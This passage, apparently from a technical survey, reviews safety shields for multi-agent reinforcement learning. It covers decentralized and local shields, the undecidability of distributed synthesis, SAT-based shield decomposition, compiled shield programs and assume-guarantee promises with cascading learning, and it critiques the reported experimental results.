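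The agents learned with deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network. They could see their relative position and velocity with full observation, but only the position with partial observation. Each entry is an average over 10 runs with full observation or 50 with partial observation.

| Observation | Start | Centralized shield | Decentralized shield | No shield | Violations without shield |
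|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Fixed | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 90.7 ± 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Full | Random | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 93.7 ± 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Partial | Fixed | 70.9 ± 5.8 | 82.8 ± 2.3 | 67.8 ± 3.0 | 34.3 |
| Partial | Random | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 2.4 | 115.7 |

With full observation, the two kinds of shield did equally well. With partial observation and random starting positions, the unshielded agents had more than one violation per test episode, while the shielded agents had none. The unshielded agents had no memory, so they could not tell whether they were drifting slowly or heading for a collision at full speed, whereas the shields track the velocity from one label to the next.

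Agents with the decentralized shield earned 10 to 12 points more than those with the centralized one, which is surprising because the decentralized shield permits fewer joint actions. Melcer and colleagues later suggested why decentralized shields might perform as well as centralized ones. A centralized shield may allow an agent's action once and then block it in what looks to the agent like the same situation, because another agent has chosen differently. To an agent that learns alone, the environment then seems to change for no reason. A local shield's response doesn't depend on the other agents' current choices, so its corrections are easier to learn from.

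However, the advantage has not been reproduced. In the repeat with 50 runs, the decentralized shield scored 26.0 ± 3.2 and the centralized shield 29.7 ± 3.8 with random starts and partial observation. With fixed starts, they scored 33.6 and 33.1. The shorter 2024 paper reports 83.1 and 81.3 for random starts. These differences are too small to show that either shield is better for this task.

### With the shields switched off

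The 2022 experiments, unlike those from 2021, showed how well agents trained with shields avoid each other without them. In 100 test episodes without shields on the ISR map with fixed starts, agents trained with the centralized shield had 50.6 collisions, those trained with the decentralized shield had 25.8, and those trained without a shield had 12.3. In the momentum task with partial observation and random starts, the corresponding numbers of violations were 191.6, 235.1 and 115.7.

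In these settings, the agents had come to rely on their shields, and removing the shields after training left them less safe than agents that had learned from their own collisions. The results varied on the other maps. On Pentagon with fixed starts, agents trained with the decentralized shield had 5.4 collisions after it was removed, about as many as agents trained without a shield, while agents trained with the centralized shield had 66.9. That would fit the idea that an agent can learn a local shield's rules more easily. But on SUNY with random starts, agents trained with the decentralized shield had the most collisions, 17.3, compared with 10.4 for agents trained with the centralized shield and 0.4 for agents trained without one.

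## Local shields when agents observe different things

The local shields from 2022 stay coordinated because every agent reads the same label. Many teams have no such label. For example, when two robots with short-range sensors are too far apart to see each other, neither knows the joint state, but they still have to choose moves that are safe together.

### Two agents that cannot see each other

Melcer and colleagues illustrate the problem in their 2024 paper on shield decomposition, with a circle and a triangle on a 3-by-3 grid. Each agent sees only the cells that touch its own, including diagonally. Suppose that both agents have to move at every step, and that the circle is in the top-left corner and sees nobody. The triangle may then be in any of five cells, and two of them are dangerous:

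- If the triangle is in the top-right corner, the agents collide when the circle moves right and the triangle moves left.
- If the triangle is in the bottom-left corner, they collide when the circle moves down and the triangle moves up.

In each case, only one agent needs to give up its dangerous move. But the circle can't tell the two cases apart. If the designer makes it give way in both, it may not move right or down, which leaves it with no moves. So the triangle can't always have right of way, although that would work if both agents could see the whole grid.

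One rule that works is for an agent to move clockwise around the edge of the grid when it sees no other agent. When the agents see each other, each knows both positions, so they can use any safe joint action that the designer fixed in advance. The designer has to choose the moves for many states together, because a choice that is harmless in one state can leave an agent stuck in another.

### Why no algorithm solves every case

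No algorithm can, for every safety rule and description of what each agent observes, either return a set of local controllers or report that none exist.

In *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied the general problem of finding one finite-state program per processor so that the programs together satisfy a temporal-logic formula for all inputs. They showed that this problem is undecidable even for two processors that receive separate inputs and do not communicate. Finkbeiner and Schewe give a newer proof in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, also by reduction from the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, ever stops, and no algorithm can do this for all machines.

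In the proof, the environment signals each process when to start writing out the successive configurations of the Turing machine, meaning the contents of its memory after each step. Neither process can observe when the other starts. The formula requires each process to write the first two configurations correctly. It also requires that whenever one process writes a configuration while the other writes the next one, the pair they write afterwards is also consecutive.

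This is enough to force both processes to write the whole computation correctly. If process B started one configuration later than process A, then A writes its sixth configuration while B writes its fifth, and the sixth has to follow from the fifth. A's inputs do not reveal whether B started at that moment, so A must always write the next configuration correctly, and so must B for the same reason. The formula also requires both processes to reach the halting state. Programs that satisfy it exist if and only if the Turing machine halts, so an algorithm that could always find them would solve the halting problem.

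Tripakis (2001; journal version 2004), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, found a similar limit for observers that do not act. Each observer records only some of the events in a run, and the question is whether their records together always suffice to tell good runs from bad ones. An algorithm can answer this for one observer but not for two or more. Tripakis used this result to show that a related problem of decentralized control is also undecidable.

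The halting proof relies on a requirement that something eventually happens, which a safety specification cannot express. *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) proves that the problem is decidable for a class of safety rules if the processes receive entirely separate inputs from the environment. It becomes undecidable again if a third process receives the inputs of both the others, even if all programs must have finite memory. Neither result transfers directly to robots on a grid, whose moves affect what they and others see next. But overlapping fields of view are common in teams, so restricting the rule to safety does not remove the difficulty.

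According to the control theory paper *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015), an algorithm can decide whether local supervisors can enforce a safety rule if the system is allowed to get stuck, but the question is undecidable if the system must always remain able to complete its task. A shield falls between these cases because it must always leave the agents an action but need not let them reach their goals.

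### What the results leave open

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that always stops and is right for every input. Local shields may still be common, or easy to find for a particular team. Finkbeiner and Schewe point out that a computer can find finite-state programs, if they exist, by trying all candidates. The search never ends if there are none.

They also proved that the problem is decidable if the agents can be ranked by how much they know, so that each agent has all the information of those below it. For example, a drone might see everything a ground robot sees. A team with a shared label is the simplest case, because all its agents have the same information. Even with such a ranking, the worst-case computing time for the general problem is a tower of exponentials that gets taller with each additional level of knowledge.

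Limiting the agents' memory also makes the problem decidable. If an agent's permitted actions depend only on its current observation, its local shield is a finite table that lists the permitted actions for each observation. There are only finitely many such tables, but still far too many to try them all. An agent with five actions and 20 possible observations has about 7 × 10²⁹ possible tables, even excluding those that permit no action for some observation.

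### From states to observations

The 2024 method of Melcer and colleagues searches for such tables much more efficiently, by again starting from a finished centralized shield. Let $C(q)$ be the set of joint actions that this shield permits in state $q$, and let $\mathrm{obs}_i(q)$ be the set of observations that agent $i$ might receive there. The task is to find a list $D_i(o_i)$ of permitted actions for each agent and observation. For every state $q$ that the team can reach under the centralized shield, and all observations possible in $q$, the lists must satisfy

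$$\emptyset \neq D_1(o_1) \times \dots \times D_n(o_n) \subseteq C(q).$$

As with a shared label, every combination of permitted actions must be safe. The difference is that one list now has to work in every state that looks the same to the agent. The method builds the lists as follows:

1. For each state, it finds all the ways to split the safe joint actions into individual lists to which nothing more can be added.
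2. It chooses one of these options for each state. Let $A_i^q$ be the resulting list for agent $i$ in state $q$.
3. For each observation, it keeps only the actions that are on the agent's list in every state where that observation is possible:

$$D_i(o_i) = \bigcap_{q \,:\, o_i \in \mathrm{obs}_i(q)} A_i^q.$$

4. If any of these lists is empty, the choice in step 2 has failed.

Step 3 can only remove actions, so the result is safe whatever the method chooses in step 2. But a bad choice can leave an agent with no allowed actions.

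Melcer and colleagues give a small example. Two agents each choose between actions $a_0$ and $a_1$. In state $s_0$ they must choose the same action, and in state $s_1$ they must choose different ones. Only the first agent can tell which state they are in. If the designer fixes the first agent's action as $a_0$, the second agent has to choose $a_0$ in one state and $a_1$ in the other, which it can't do because it can't tell the states apart. If the designer fixes the second agent's action instead, the first agent can adapt to it, and the team is safe. So the agent that sees more should be the one that adapts. If neither agent could tell the states apart, no pair of actions would be safe in both.

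The simpler version of the method, which Melcer and colleagues call naive, makes an arbitrary choice for each state and fails if any list ends up empty. The better version encodes the choices for all states together as a SAT problem, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Some variables represent the option chosen for each state, and others represent the actions on each list. The formula requires that every state has a chosen option, that no list contains an action that a chosen option excludes, and that every list contains at least one action.

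SAT is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large instances quickly, but modern solvers handle many of them well. For one of the test environments below, which has 2,400 states and 3,856 options in total, the computation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

Agents can also use limited memory. The method then treats an agent's last few observations as one longer observation. This helps when agents have momentum but see only positions.

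### Shields the method can miss

Melcer and colleagues proved that lists that meet the condition keep the team out of unsafe states and always leave it at least one available joint action. Because the condition also requires every permitted combination to be possible in the environment, the method doesn't need the 2022 assumption that all joint actions are always available.

The paper has no theorem about when a decomposition exists or how hard it is to find. The algorithm always stops, but it sometimes reports failure when safe local shields exist. Melcer and colleagues attribute this to undecidability, which is a good explanation if the shields may have unlimited memory. Undecidability can't explain the failures for shields with limited memory, because only finitely many tables are possible. The method is stricter than safety requires, because its lists have to be safe in every state that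 the *centralized* shield would allow, including states that the local shields would never let the team enter.

Melcer and colleagues warn that the method might also fail to find a shield if the abstraction is too coarse. For example, a model that merges all positions two or more cells apart into one state cannot distinguish agents that could collide in the next step from agents at opposite ends of the map.

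As in the 2022 work, the designer has to compute the centralized shield first, so the method is no easier to scale to large teams. All the experiments used two agents.

### Results with limited sight

For the first new test, Melcer and colleagues reused the four grid maps but let agents see each other only within two moves. Both versions of the method worked without memory, because agents that can't see each other are too far apart to collide in one step, so any move is safe. On the ISR map with random starts, agents with the two kinds of local shield averaged 61.1 and 45.0 points. Agents with a centralized shield averaged 61.8, while unshielded agents averaged 5.6 and had about 113 violations in 100 test episodes.

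The paper's main comparison shows only this map. On SUNY with random starts, every group averaged −49.0, about what agents get if they wander until time runs out. The same happened to all the shielded groups on MIT with fixed starts. These results confirm that the shields prevent collisions, but they can't show how much the shields reduce performance, since the agents did not learn the task with or without them.

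The second test was harder. Agents on an open grid had to move at every step and could see only neighboring cells. Each had a flashlight that extended its sight to five cells for one step and then needed several steps to recharge. The naive version failed here, as did the 2022 method, and only the SAT version found local shields. The table gives average scores on a 6-by-6 grid with random starts:

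| Recharge time | Local, no memory | Local, one past observation | Local, two past observations | Centralized shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 4 steps | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| 5 steps | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

The shielded agents had no violations, while the unshielded ones had between five and seven in 100 episodes. The local shields did have a drawback, which grew as the flashlight became available less often, but memory reduced it. As Tripakis and Amato explain, an agent that has just used its flashlight can still estimate roughly where the other one is a step later, so it can move fairly freely. After another step, its estimate is much less precise and it has to be careful. A local shield without memory loses this information as soon as the light goes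 out.

Each additional past observation makes the lists much harder to compute. With no memory, the SAT problem had about 15,000 variables. With one past observation it had 600,000 and took 3 seconds, and with two it had almost 26 million and took 273 seconds.

On a 10-by-10 grid, agents using local shields with one past observation scored higher than agents using the centralized shield when the flashlight recharged in two or three steps. With two steps, they scored 57.2 ± 2.4, against 16.9 ± 14.3. Each average covers only ten runs, and results under the centralized shield varied widely. With four steps, reported only in the appendix, agents using these local shields scored −55.1, while unshielded agents scored 49.8. The shields can therefore reduce performance in the flashlight tasks, where the agents' limited sight matters most, although Melcer and colleagues say that they don't in many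 environments.

### Writing the safe behaviour as a program

The decomposition method leaves it to a solver to find rules that the agents can follow without seeing each other. Yang and Yoshida let the designer write them instead, in a small process language. Its main building blocks are these:

- $Sh.P$ means that the next state must be in the set $Sh$, after which the program continues as $P$.
- $P_1 \parallel_g P_2$ means that the program continues as $P_1$ if the current state is in the set $g$, and as $P_2$ otherwise.
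- $\mu X.P$ repeats $P$ from the start whenever it reaches $X$.
- *idle* ends the program successfully, and *fail* ends it unsuccessfully.

A designer who only wants the team to remain in safe states forever could write $\mu X.S_{safe}.X$.

A compiler first turns the program into an automaton that tracks which part of the program applies. The compiler then builds a global machine, which combines the automaton's state with the set of environment states possible at that point. The global machine outputs a list of actions for each agent, and every combination of one action from each list leads to a state that the program allows.

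An agent can't run the global machine because it doesn't see the full state of the environment. The compiler therefore builds a local machine for each agent. This machine tracks every state the global machine could be in, given what the agent has observed so far. It ignores states in which the program has already failed, as long as another state is possible, and permits only actions that are on the agent's list in every remaining state. If no action is permitted, or if only failed states are possible, the machine reports a shield failure.

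Unlike the 2024 tables, a local machine can use observations from any number of steps ago. However, if the global machine has $m$ states, a local machine can have up to $2^m$.

### Blind agents at a crossing

Yang and Yoshida demonstrate this with two agents that see nothing. Agent 1 has to move down twice to reach its target, and agent 2 has to move right twice. Their paths cross in the middle, so they collide if both move in the first step.

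A blind agent always has the same observation, so a shield that uses only the current observation must always give it the same list. Such a shield can keep the team safe by listing only "stay" for each agent, but no safe shield of this kind lets both agents reach their targets. Agent 1's list would have to include "down" and agent 2's "right", and the agents could choose both actions in the first step. Yang and Yoshida write that no such shield can be constructed here, which is true only if the shield must also let both agents reach their targets.

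A sequence agreed in advance solves the problem. The designer's program specifies the state that the team must be in after each step, and the two local machines then permit exactly one action at a time:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | stay | Agent 1 is at the crossing |
| 2 | down | right | Agent 1 is at its target, agent 2 at the crossing |
| 3 | stay | right | Both agents are at their targets |
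| 4 | stay | stay | Nothing changes |

The agents infer the missing information by counting steps. Agent 2 can't see agent 1 leave the crossing, but it knows that agent 1 must leave in step 2.

The 2024 decomposition would reject this plan even with enough memory to count the steps. Under the centralized shield, both agents could have stayed put in step 1. The decomposition would therefore check whether "down" and "right" are safe together in step 2 from the starting positions, and find a collision. It cannot take into account that the plan never leads to that state.

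Yang and Yoshida checked their shield with PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a model. The computed probabilities of a collision and of a shield failure were both zero, whatever policies the agents used. The agents have nothing to learn in this example, though, since they never have more than one option. The plan also depends on the model being accurate. If agent 1's wheels slipped in step 2 and it remained at the crossing, agent 2's shield would still require it to move right.

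### Path-finding with two or three agents

For a more general test, Yang and Yoshida placed agents on small grids with obstacles and compared two programs. The first, $P_1$, only requires the team to always stay in safe states. It does not distinguish between observations, so its lists must suit many different states at once, and it often makes agents stay where they are. The second, $P_2$, has a separate case for each combination of observations and therefore allows many more moves.

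The agents chose at random from their permitted actions. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome. Neither shield had any collisions, and $P_1$ had no shield failures.

| Grid and agents | Sight radius | Collision, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, $P_1$ | Success, $P_2$ | Shield failure, $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, two agents | 2 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.051 | 0.929 | 0 |
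| 4 × 4, two agents | 1 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.055 | 0.906 | 0 |
| 4 × 4, two agents | 0 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.046 | 0.295 | 0.325 |
| 3 × 3, three agents | 1 | 0.986 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.292 | 0.363 |
| 4 × 4, three agents | 2 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.533 | 0.022 |
| 4 × 4, three agents | 1 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.256 | 0.414 |

With two agents that could see two cells away, $P_2$ reduced the collision rate from 0.727 to zero and raised the success rate from 0.273 to 0.929. This is impressive given that the agents moved at random on a grid where nine of the 16 cells were obstacles. But the rules were lenient, because agents collided only if they were in the same cell. They could therefore swap places in a narrow passage, which most other experiments on shields forbid.

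Yang and Yoshida also trained two agents with Q-learning on a 3-by-3 grid. The shielded agents never collided, and no shield failures occurred. The most successful agents used $P_2$, whether it was active during training or added afterwards. Agents with $P_1$ did little better than chance, because the shield hardly let them move.

### What zero collisions means when shields fail

With three agents and a sight radius of 1 on the larger grid, $P_2$ also had no collisions, but in 41.4% of runs it reached a point where it had no safe action to offer. The table counts these runs as shield failures, not collisions, so the zero means only that no agents collided while their shields were working. The results don't show what would have happened after a shield failed, when a real robot would still have to do something, even if it only stopped. If every failure led to a collision, the collision rate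 would be 41.4%. That is still less than half the rate without a shield, but the shield would be far from guaranteeing safety.

An agent whose shield fails can't always avoid a collision by stopping. All the agents in these tests were able to stay where they were, and they would be safe if they all stopped at once. But the agents can't communicate, so the others don't know when one agent's shield fails, and their own shields may still permit moves that rely on that agent getting out of the way. At the crossing, for example, agent 2 would run into agent 1 if agent 1 stopped there in step 2.

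Yang and Yoshida attribute the failures to limited observation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because $P_1$ never failed with the same sight radius. Safe actions existed, but $P_2$ selects the lists that allow the most joint actions in each case, without checking whether an agent that can't tell the cases apart will have any allowed actions left. The 2024 method handles this conflict with a SAT solver, and Yang and Yoshida suggest adding one to their compiler. The 2024 method produces no shield if any list would be empty, so the designer learns about the problem before the agents start moving.

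## Local shields built from promises made in a fixed order

The methods of Melcer and colleagues and of Yang and Yoshida produce local shields, but they start from a model of the whole team, and that model grows exponentially with the number of agents. Brorholt and colleagues (AAMAS 2025) compute each agent's shield from the few variables that agent observes, without building a joint shield. To make the shields work together, the designer gives each agent a promise to keep, which other agents' shields may rely on.

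### A shield for part of the state

Suppose the team's state $s$ is a list of variables and agent $i$ observes only some of them, called the projection $\mathrm{prj}_i(s)$. The designer projects the model in the same way, so the agent's local model contains every change in its observed variables that is possible in any global state with the same projection. The designer treats the other agents' actions as part of the environment and solves the resulting small safety game as if there were only one agent.

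The safety rule also needs a projection onto what each agent observes. Counting a local state as safe whenever it matches some safe global state can let the team reach an unsafe state, as Brorholt and colleagues show with two agents that each control one bit and see only that bit. Both bits start at 0, each agent may leave its bit alone or set it to 1, and only the state (1, 1) is unsafe. Under this projection, 1 is safe for the first agent because (1, 0) is safe, and 1 is safe for the second because (0, 1) is safe. Both local shields would let their agents set the bit, and the team could reach (1, 1) in one step.

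A local state may therefore count as safe only if every global state behind it is safe. For a set of safe states $\varphi$, this gives the restricted projection

$$\overline{\mathrm{prj}}_i(\varphi) = \{\, o \mid \text{every } s \text{ with } \mathrm{prj}_i(s) = o \text{ is in } \varphi \,\}.$$

In the example, neither agent may set its bit to 1, because the other might do the same and (1, 1) is unsafe. This restriction is safe but leaves only (0, 0) of the three safe joint actions.

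Local shields built this way are always safe together. Agent $i$ observes every run of the team as a run of its local model, so if the team left $\varphi$, the agent would be in a local state that its shield rules out. However, such shields often don't exist.

### Why a middle car has no shield

The main example is a line of $n$ cars, numbered from back to front. Agents drive cars 1 to $n-1$, and the environment drives the front car. Once a second, each agent lowers its car's speed by 2 metres per second, keeps it the same or raises it by 2. Speeds range from −10 (reversing) to 20. Car $i$ observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance $d_i$ between them. Every distance must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, they are damaged and stop, and their agents can no longer control them.

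Making each car responsible for the gap in front of it seems natural, and it works for car 1, at the back. Suppose cars 1 and 2 are both travelling at 20 metres per second. Car 2 might start braking now and continue until it is reversing at full speed. If it does, and car 1 keeps its speed for one more second before braking as hard as it can, car 1 ends up 30 metres closer to car 2. So car 1's shield lets it keep its speed only if the gap is larger than 30 metres, and otherwise makes it brake.

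The same approach fails for car 2. Its local model treats car 1 as part of the environment, so car 2 has to allow for car 1 hitting it from behind. Car 2 cannot escape without running into car 3, and once damaged it can't avoid a crash with car 3 either, because car 3 may reverse into it. No position is safe, so car 2 has no local shield. Letting car 2 observe the gap behind it would not help, because it still could not prevent the crash. The same is true of every agent further up the line.

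Human drivers handle this by assuming that the driver behind them will brake. If car 1's shield guarantees that car 1 never hits car 2, the designer can remove those collisions from car 2's model. The designer can then build a shield for car 2, which makes a shield for car 3 possible, and so on up the line.

### From promises to shields

This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for verifying systems with several components. The notation $\langle A \rangle\, C\, \langle G \rangle$ means that component $C$ guarantees $G$ as long as the assumption $A$ holds. If $C_1$ guarantees $G_1$ without any assumption, and $C_2$ guarantees the safety rule $\varphi$ assuming $G_1$, then the two components together ensure $\varphi$. Here, the components are the shielded agents, and the designer uses the promises to build their shields, whereas in verification the engineer checks components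 that already exist.

Each promise is a set of states $\varphi_i$ that agent $i$ must not let the team leave. The designer chooses the promises so that a state satisfying all of them also satisfies the team's safety specification. The designer also puts the agents in a fixed order, and agent $i$ may assume only the promises of agents 1 to $i-1$, so the first agent can assume none.

Let $T$ be the model of the whole team. Let $T_{<i}$ be the same model without any transition that the most permissive centralized shield for $\varphi_1 \cap \dots \cap \varphi_{i-1}$ would block. For agent $i$, the designer needs a local shield $D_i$ such that

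$$(T_{<i})^i \models_{D_i} \overline{\mathrm{prj}}_i(\varphi_i).$$

The superscript $i$ means that the model has been reduced to what agent $i$ observes. The formula means that an agent that obeys $D_i$ never leaves the restricted projection of its promise, provided that earlier agents keep theirs. Brorholt and colleagues proved that if every agent has such a shield, the whole team keeps every promise:

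$$T \models_{D_1, \dots, D_n} \varphi_1 \cap \dots \cap \varphi_n.$$

As with any shield, the team must start in a state from which it can stay safe. The proof goes through the agents in order:

1. Agent 1 assumes nothing, so $T_{<1} = T$. Its shield keeps $\varphi_1$ in the local model, and therefore also in the full one, whatever the other agents do.
2. Now suppose that the shields of agents 1 to $i-1$ keep their promises. The most permissive shield for these promises allows everything that any shield for them allows. The real team therefore never makes a transition that is missing from $T_{<i}$.
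3. The shield $D_i$ keeps $\varphi_i$ in $T_{<i}$. Removing transitions cannot make a safe system unsafe, so $D_i$ also keeps $\varphi_i$ when the earlier agents use their actual shields.
4. Repeating this up to agent $n$ shows that the team keeps all the promises, and so obeys the safety specification.

The model $T_{<i}$ is used only in the proof. Computing it directly would require solving the large game, so in practice the designer can instead write the promise into the small local model, for example by leaving rear-end collisions out of the model for a pair of cars.

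### Why the order matters

Without an order, two agents could each rely on the other to prevent the same accident. For example, suppose two robots are holding up a beam that falls only if both let go at once, and each promises that the beam will stay up. If each robot may assume the other's promise, neither robot's model contains the case where both let go, so letting go looks safe and both shields permit it. With a fixed order, the first robot can assume nothing and has to hold on, so the second can safely hold on or let go.

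Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) say that rules whose assumptions and guarantees depend on each other are a known source of false proofs. *Dependency-based Compositional Synthesis (Full Version)* (2020) gives an example of a similar deadlock, in which two components must each eventually send the other a message. Neither component can do better than to wait for the other's message first, because if that message never comes, the goal fails anyway. But if both wait, neither sends anything. The deadlock depends on the goal being something that must eventually happen. For safety rules, strategies that are the best possible response to anything the others do can be combined without this problem. The paper's method also synthesizes components one after another, so the idea of ordering components predates its use for shields.

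The order is easy to break without noticing. Car 1's shield may not assume that car 2 will avoid car 3, so it has to allow for car 2 crashing and stopping. Brorholt and colleagues do not say how quickly a damaged car stops. If it stopped at once, car 1 would need 100 metres to brake from 20 metres per second. A maximum gap of 200 metres between the cars leaves room for that, but one experiment used a maximum of 50. Car 1 would then be unable to both stay within the maximum and leave enough space to stop, so no local shield would exist. Since the experiment did produce one, either damaged cars stop gradually or the local model leaves out such crashes.

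The line of cars would be safe even with the second kind of model. Until the first crash, every car ahead moves normally, so every shield's model is correct and the first crash never happens. But this argument goes forward in time and assumes that car 1 can rely on cars later in the order, which the theorem does not allow.

### Promises in a chemical plant

The second example is a plant with ten production units, each with a storage tank and an agent. Each unit has three inflows, which come from other units for free or from outside suppliers at a price that changes over time. Two consumers draw from units 9 and 10, at the end of the network. Every half second, an agent can open or close its own inflows, but it can't stop other units or consumers from drawing on its tank. It observes only the volume in its own tank and a shared clock. Every tank must stay below 50 litres, and units 9 and 10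 must not run empty.

Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone. Each flow varies randomly between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second. Consumer A can draw two flows from unit 9, totalling up to 6.3 litres per second, while the unit's one outside supplier may deliver as little as 2.15. All three inflows together would deliver at least 6.45, which is enough, but two of them come from other units that might be empty.

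The designer therefore makes every unit promise to keep its volume between 0 and 50 litres, although the safety specification requires the lower limit only for units 9 and 10. Units 1 to 3 can keep this promise without any assumptions. Units 4 and 5 can keep it on the assumption that units 1 to 3 won't run empty, and later units rely on earlier ones in the same way, up to unit 10. These stricter promises let the designer give each unit a shield that observes only its own tank.

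### Training one agent after another

Local shields keep the agents safe, but the agents still have to learn, and each one's task normally changes as the others do. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this in some teams with cascading learning, which trains the agents in sequence. Agent $i$ depends on agent $j$ if a change in $j$'s policy could change the probability of anything that $i$ observes. The algorithm works as follows:

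1. It draws a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent it depends on.
2. It picks an agent that has no arrows to untrained agents. If there is none, the dependencies form a cycle and the algorithm stops with an error.
3. It trains this agent to minimize its own cost. Agents that have finished training follow their learned policies, and the rest act at random, which makes no difference to the agent in training.
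4. It fixes the new policy and returns to step 2 until every agent has one.

Each agent therefore trains under the same conditions it will face in the finished team. It also needs to learn only from its own few variables, instead of searching the team's joint actions.

The shields help remove cyclic dependencies between agents. Without them, a car in the middle of the line would depend on the car ahead, which it has to follow, and on the car behind, which might hit it. The shields prevent that collision, so only the dependency on the car ahead remains. Training can start with the agent nearest the front and work backwards, although the promises run from back to front.

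In the plant, too, the order of training is the reverse of the order of promises. Whether unit 10 can avoid running empty depends on its suppliers, so the suppliers make their promises first. Once the suppliers can't run empty, their policies no longer affect unit 10's tank, but unit 10 still affects their tanks by drawing on them. Training therefore goes from unit 10 down to unit 1.

If training finds the best policy for each agent, given those already fixed, and that policy is unique, then the finished policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can reduce one agent's cost without raising another's. Under any other set of policies, the first agent in the training order whose policy differs has a higher cost, because the policies it depends on are unchanged and it no longer uses its only best policy.

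The policy has to be unique because an agent could otherwise have two equally good policies and no reason to choose the one that is better for the agents trained after it. In practice, it is hard to check that a learned policy is the best possible one, let alone the only best one.

Pareto optimality also does not guarantee the lowest total cost for the team. Suppose the first agent-controlled car could brake more gently, which would add 1 to its own cost and take 10 off the cost of the cars behind it. The change would help the team, but cascading learning would not make it, because each agent minimizes only its own cost.

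### Seconds instead of hours

Brorholt and colleagues tried to synthesize a centralized shield for three cars, two of them driven by agents, but stopped after 12 hours, when the synthesis was less than 3% complete. They then cut the distance limit from 200 to 50 metres, which made the model much smaller. With this limit, synthesis took 78 minutes for the centralized shield and 3 seconds for the local one.

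A local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute with the full limit of 200 metres. All the cars have the same kind of observations and promises, so one shield was enough for all nine agents in a line of ten cars. The units in the plant have either one or two outflows, so the designers needed two kinds of shield, which took less than a second to compute.

The difference comes from the number of variables. If speeds change in steps of 2 and distances in whole metres, a car's local model has about 51,000 states, while a joint model has about 164 million states for three cars and $6 \times 10^{32}$ for ten. Adding a car enlarges only the joint model. If the agents all differed, the designer would need one shield for each, so the work would grow in proportion to the size of the team, provided each agent's model stayed small. An agent whose safety depended directly on every other agent's position would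 need a local model almost as large as the joint one.

The shields need no messages while the agents act. Each car does need sensors that measure the speed and distance of the car ahead.

### Results with nine and ten agents

Brorholt and colleagues compared cascading learning to a single policy that chooses the actions of all agents. Both used the same local shields and learning method, which starts from a coarse division of the state space and refines it during training. They also trained agents without shields using MAPPO, a method in which agents' neural networks train with information about the whole team but act separately. The MAPPO agents received a penalty for every step in an unsafe state. The researchers set the penalty by starting at 100 and doubling it until safety began to worsen, which led to 1,600 for the cars and 25,600 for the plant.

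Each car learns to minimize the sum of its distances to the car ahead over 100 seconds, so it should follow closely. Each plant unit learns to minimize what it pays outside suppliers. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and evaluated the policies over 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Shield | Cost, ten cars | Cost, plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | local | 71,871 on average | – |
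| One policy for all agents | local | slightly better than random | 292 |
| Cascading learning | local | 26,435 at best | 172 at best |
| MAPPO | none | 16,854 at best, often above 100,000 | 291 at best |

If each of the nine agents adds one distance per second, the best result of cascading learning is an average gap of about 29 metres, compared with 80 metres for random actions and 19 metres for the best MAPPO policy. The researchers found that the cars under that MAPPO policy drove very close together, risking a crash. The policy scored better because nothing forced it to leave a safe distance. MAPPO agents became safer with more training but still had a significant number of violations, while the shielded agents had none during evaluation.

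Cascading learning's advantage over the single policy is good evidence for training agents one at a time, since both methods used the same shields, learning method and total number of training episodes. Cascading learning divided those episodes among its agents. The single policy did not improve with more training, probably because it had to choose among too many joint actions. In the plant, the single policy reached about the same cost as MAPPO, and cascading learning reduced that cost by about 40%.

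The comparison with MAPPO is harder to interpret because MAPPO differs from cascading learning in its learning method and training order, as well as in having no shield. The researchers also used MAPPO's default settings. They did not test it with the shields, so the results don't show how much of the difference is due to the shields.

The experiments also don't measure what the team loses by having only local shields. A centralized shield that sees both cars' actions could let car 1 follow car 2 at 20 metres per second with a gap of only a few metres, because it could make both cars brake in the same second. Car 1's local shield requires a gap of more than 30 metres at that speed. This difference could matter a great deal in a task that penalizes distance between cars, but there was no centralized shield for ten cars to compare against.

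### Finding the promises

The designer has to find the promises by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call this "an art", although they found useful promises fairly easily in both of their examples. A promise must be strong enough to help the agents that rely on it but weak enough for its own agent to keep. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains the same difficulty for two existing components. A complete description of one component is always a suitable assumption for checking the other, but using it saves no work. The assumption should be much smaller and still rule out enough bad behaviour, and finding one manually is "highly non-trivial".

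Methods that find suitable promises automatically are uncommon. According to *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems (Full Version)* (2021), most algorithms that synthesize components from assumptions and guarantees either take the assumptions from the user or first need a set of strategies for all the components. The search is harder for shields than in verification because neither the promises nor the agents' behaviour is fixed. Brorholt and colleagues suggest trial and error, for example with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines the best candidates.

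If a set of promises fails, the team may still have safe local shields, because another set, or the same promises in another order, might work. The choice also determines which safe joint actions the team loses, as it does when splitting a joint shield. For example, if the first of the two agents with one bit each promises to keep its bit at 0, the second needs no restriction, and the team keeps two safe joint actions instead of one.

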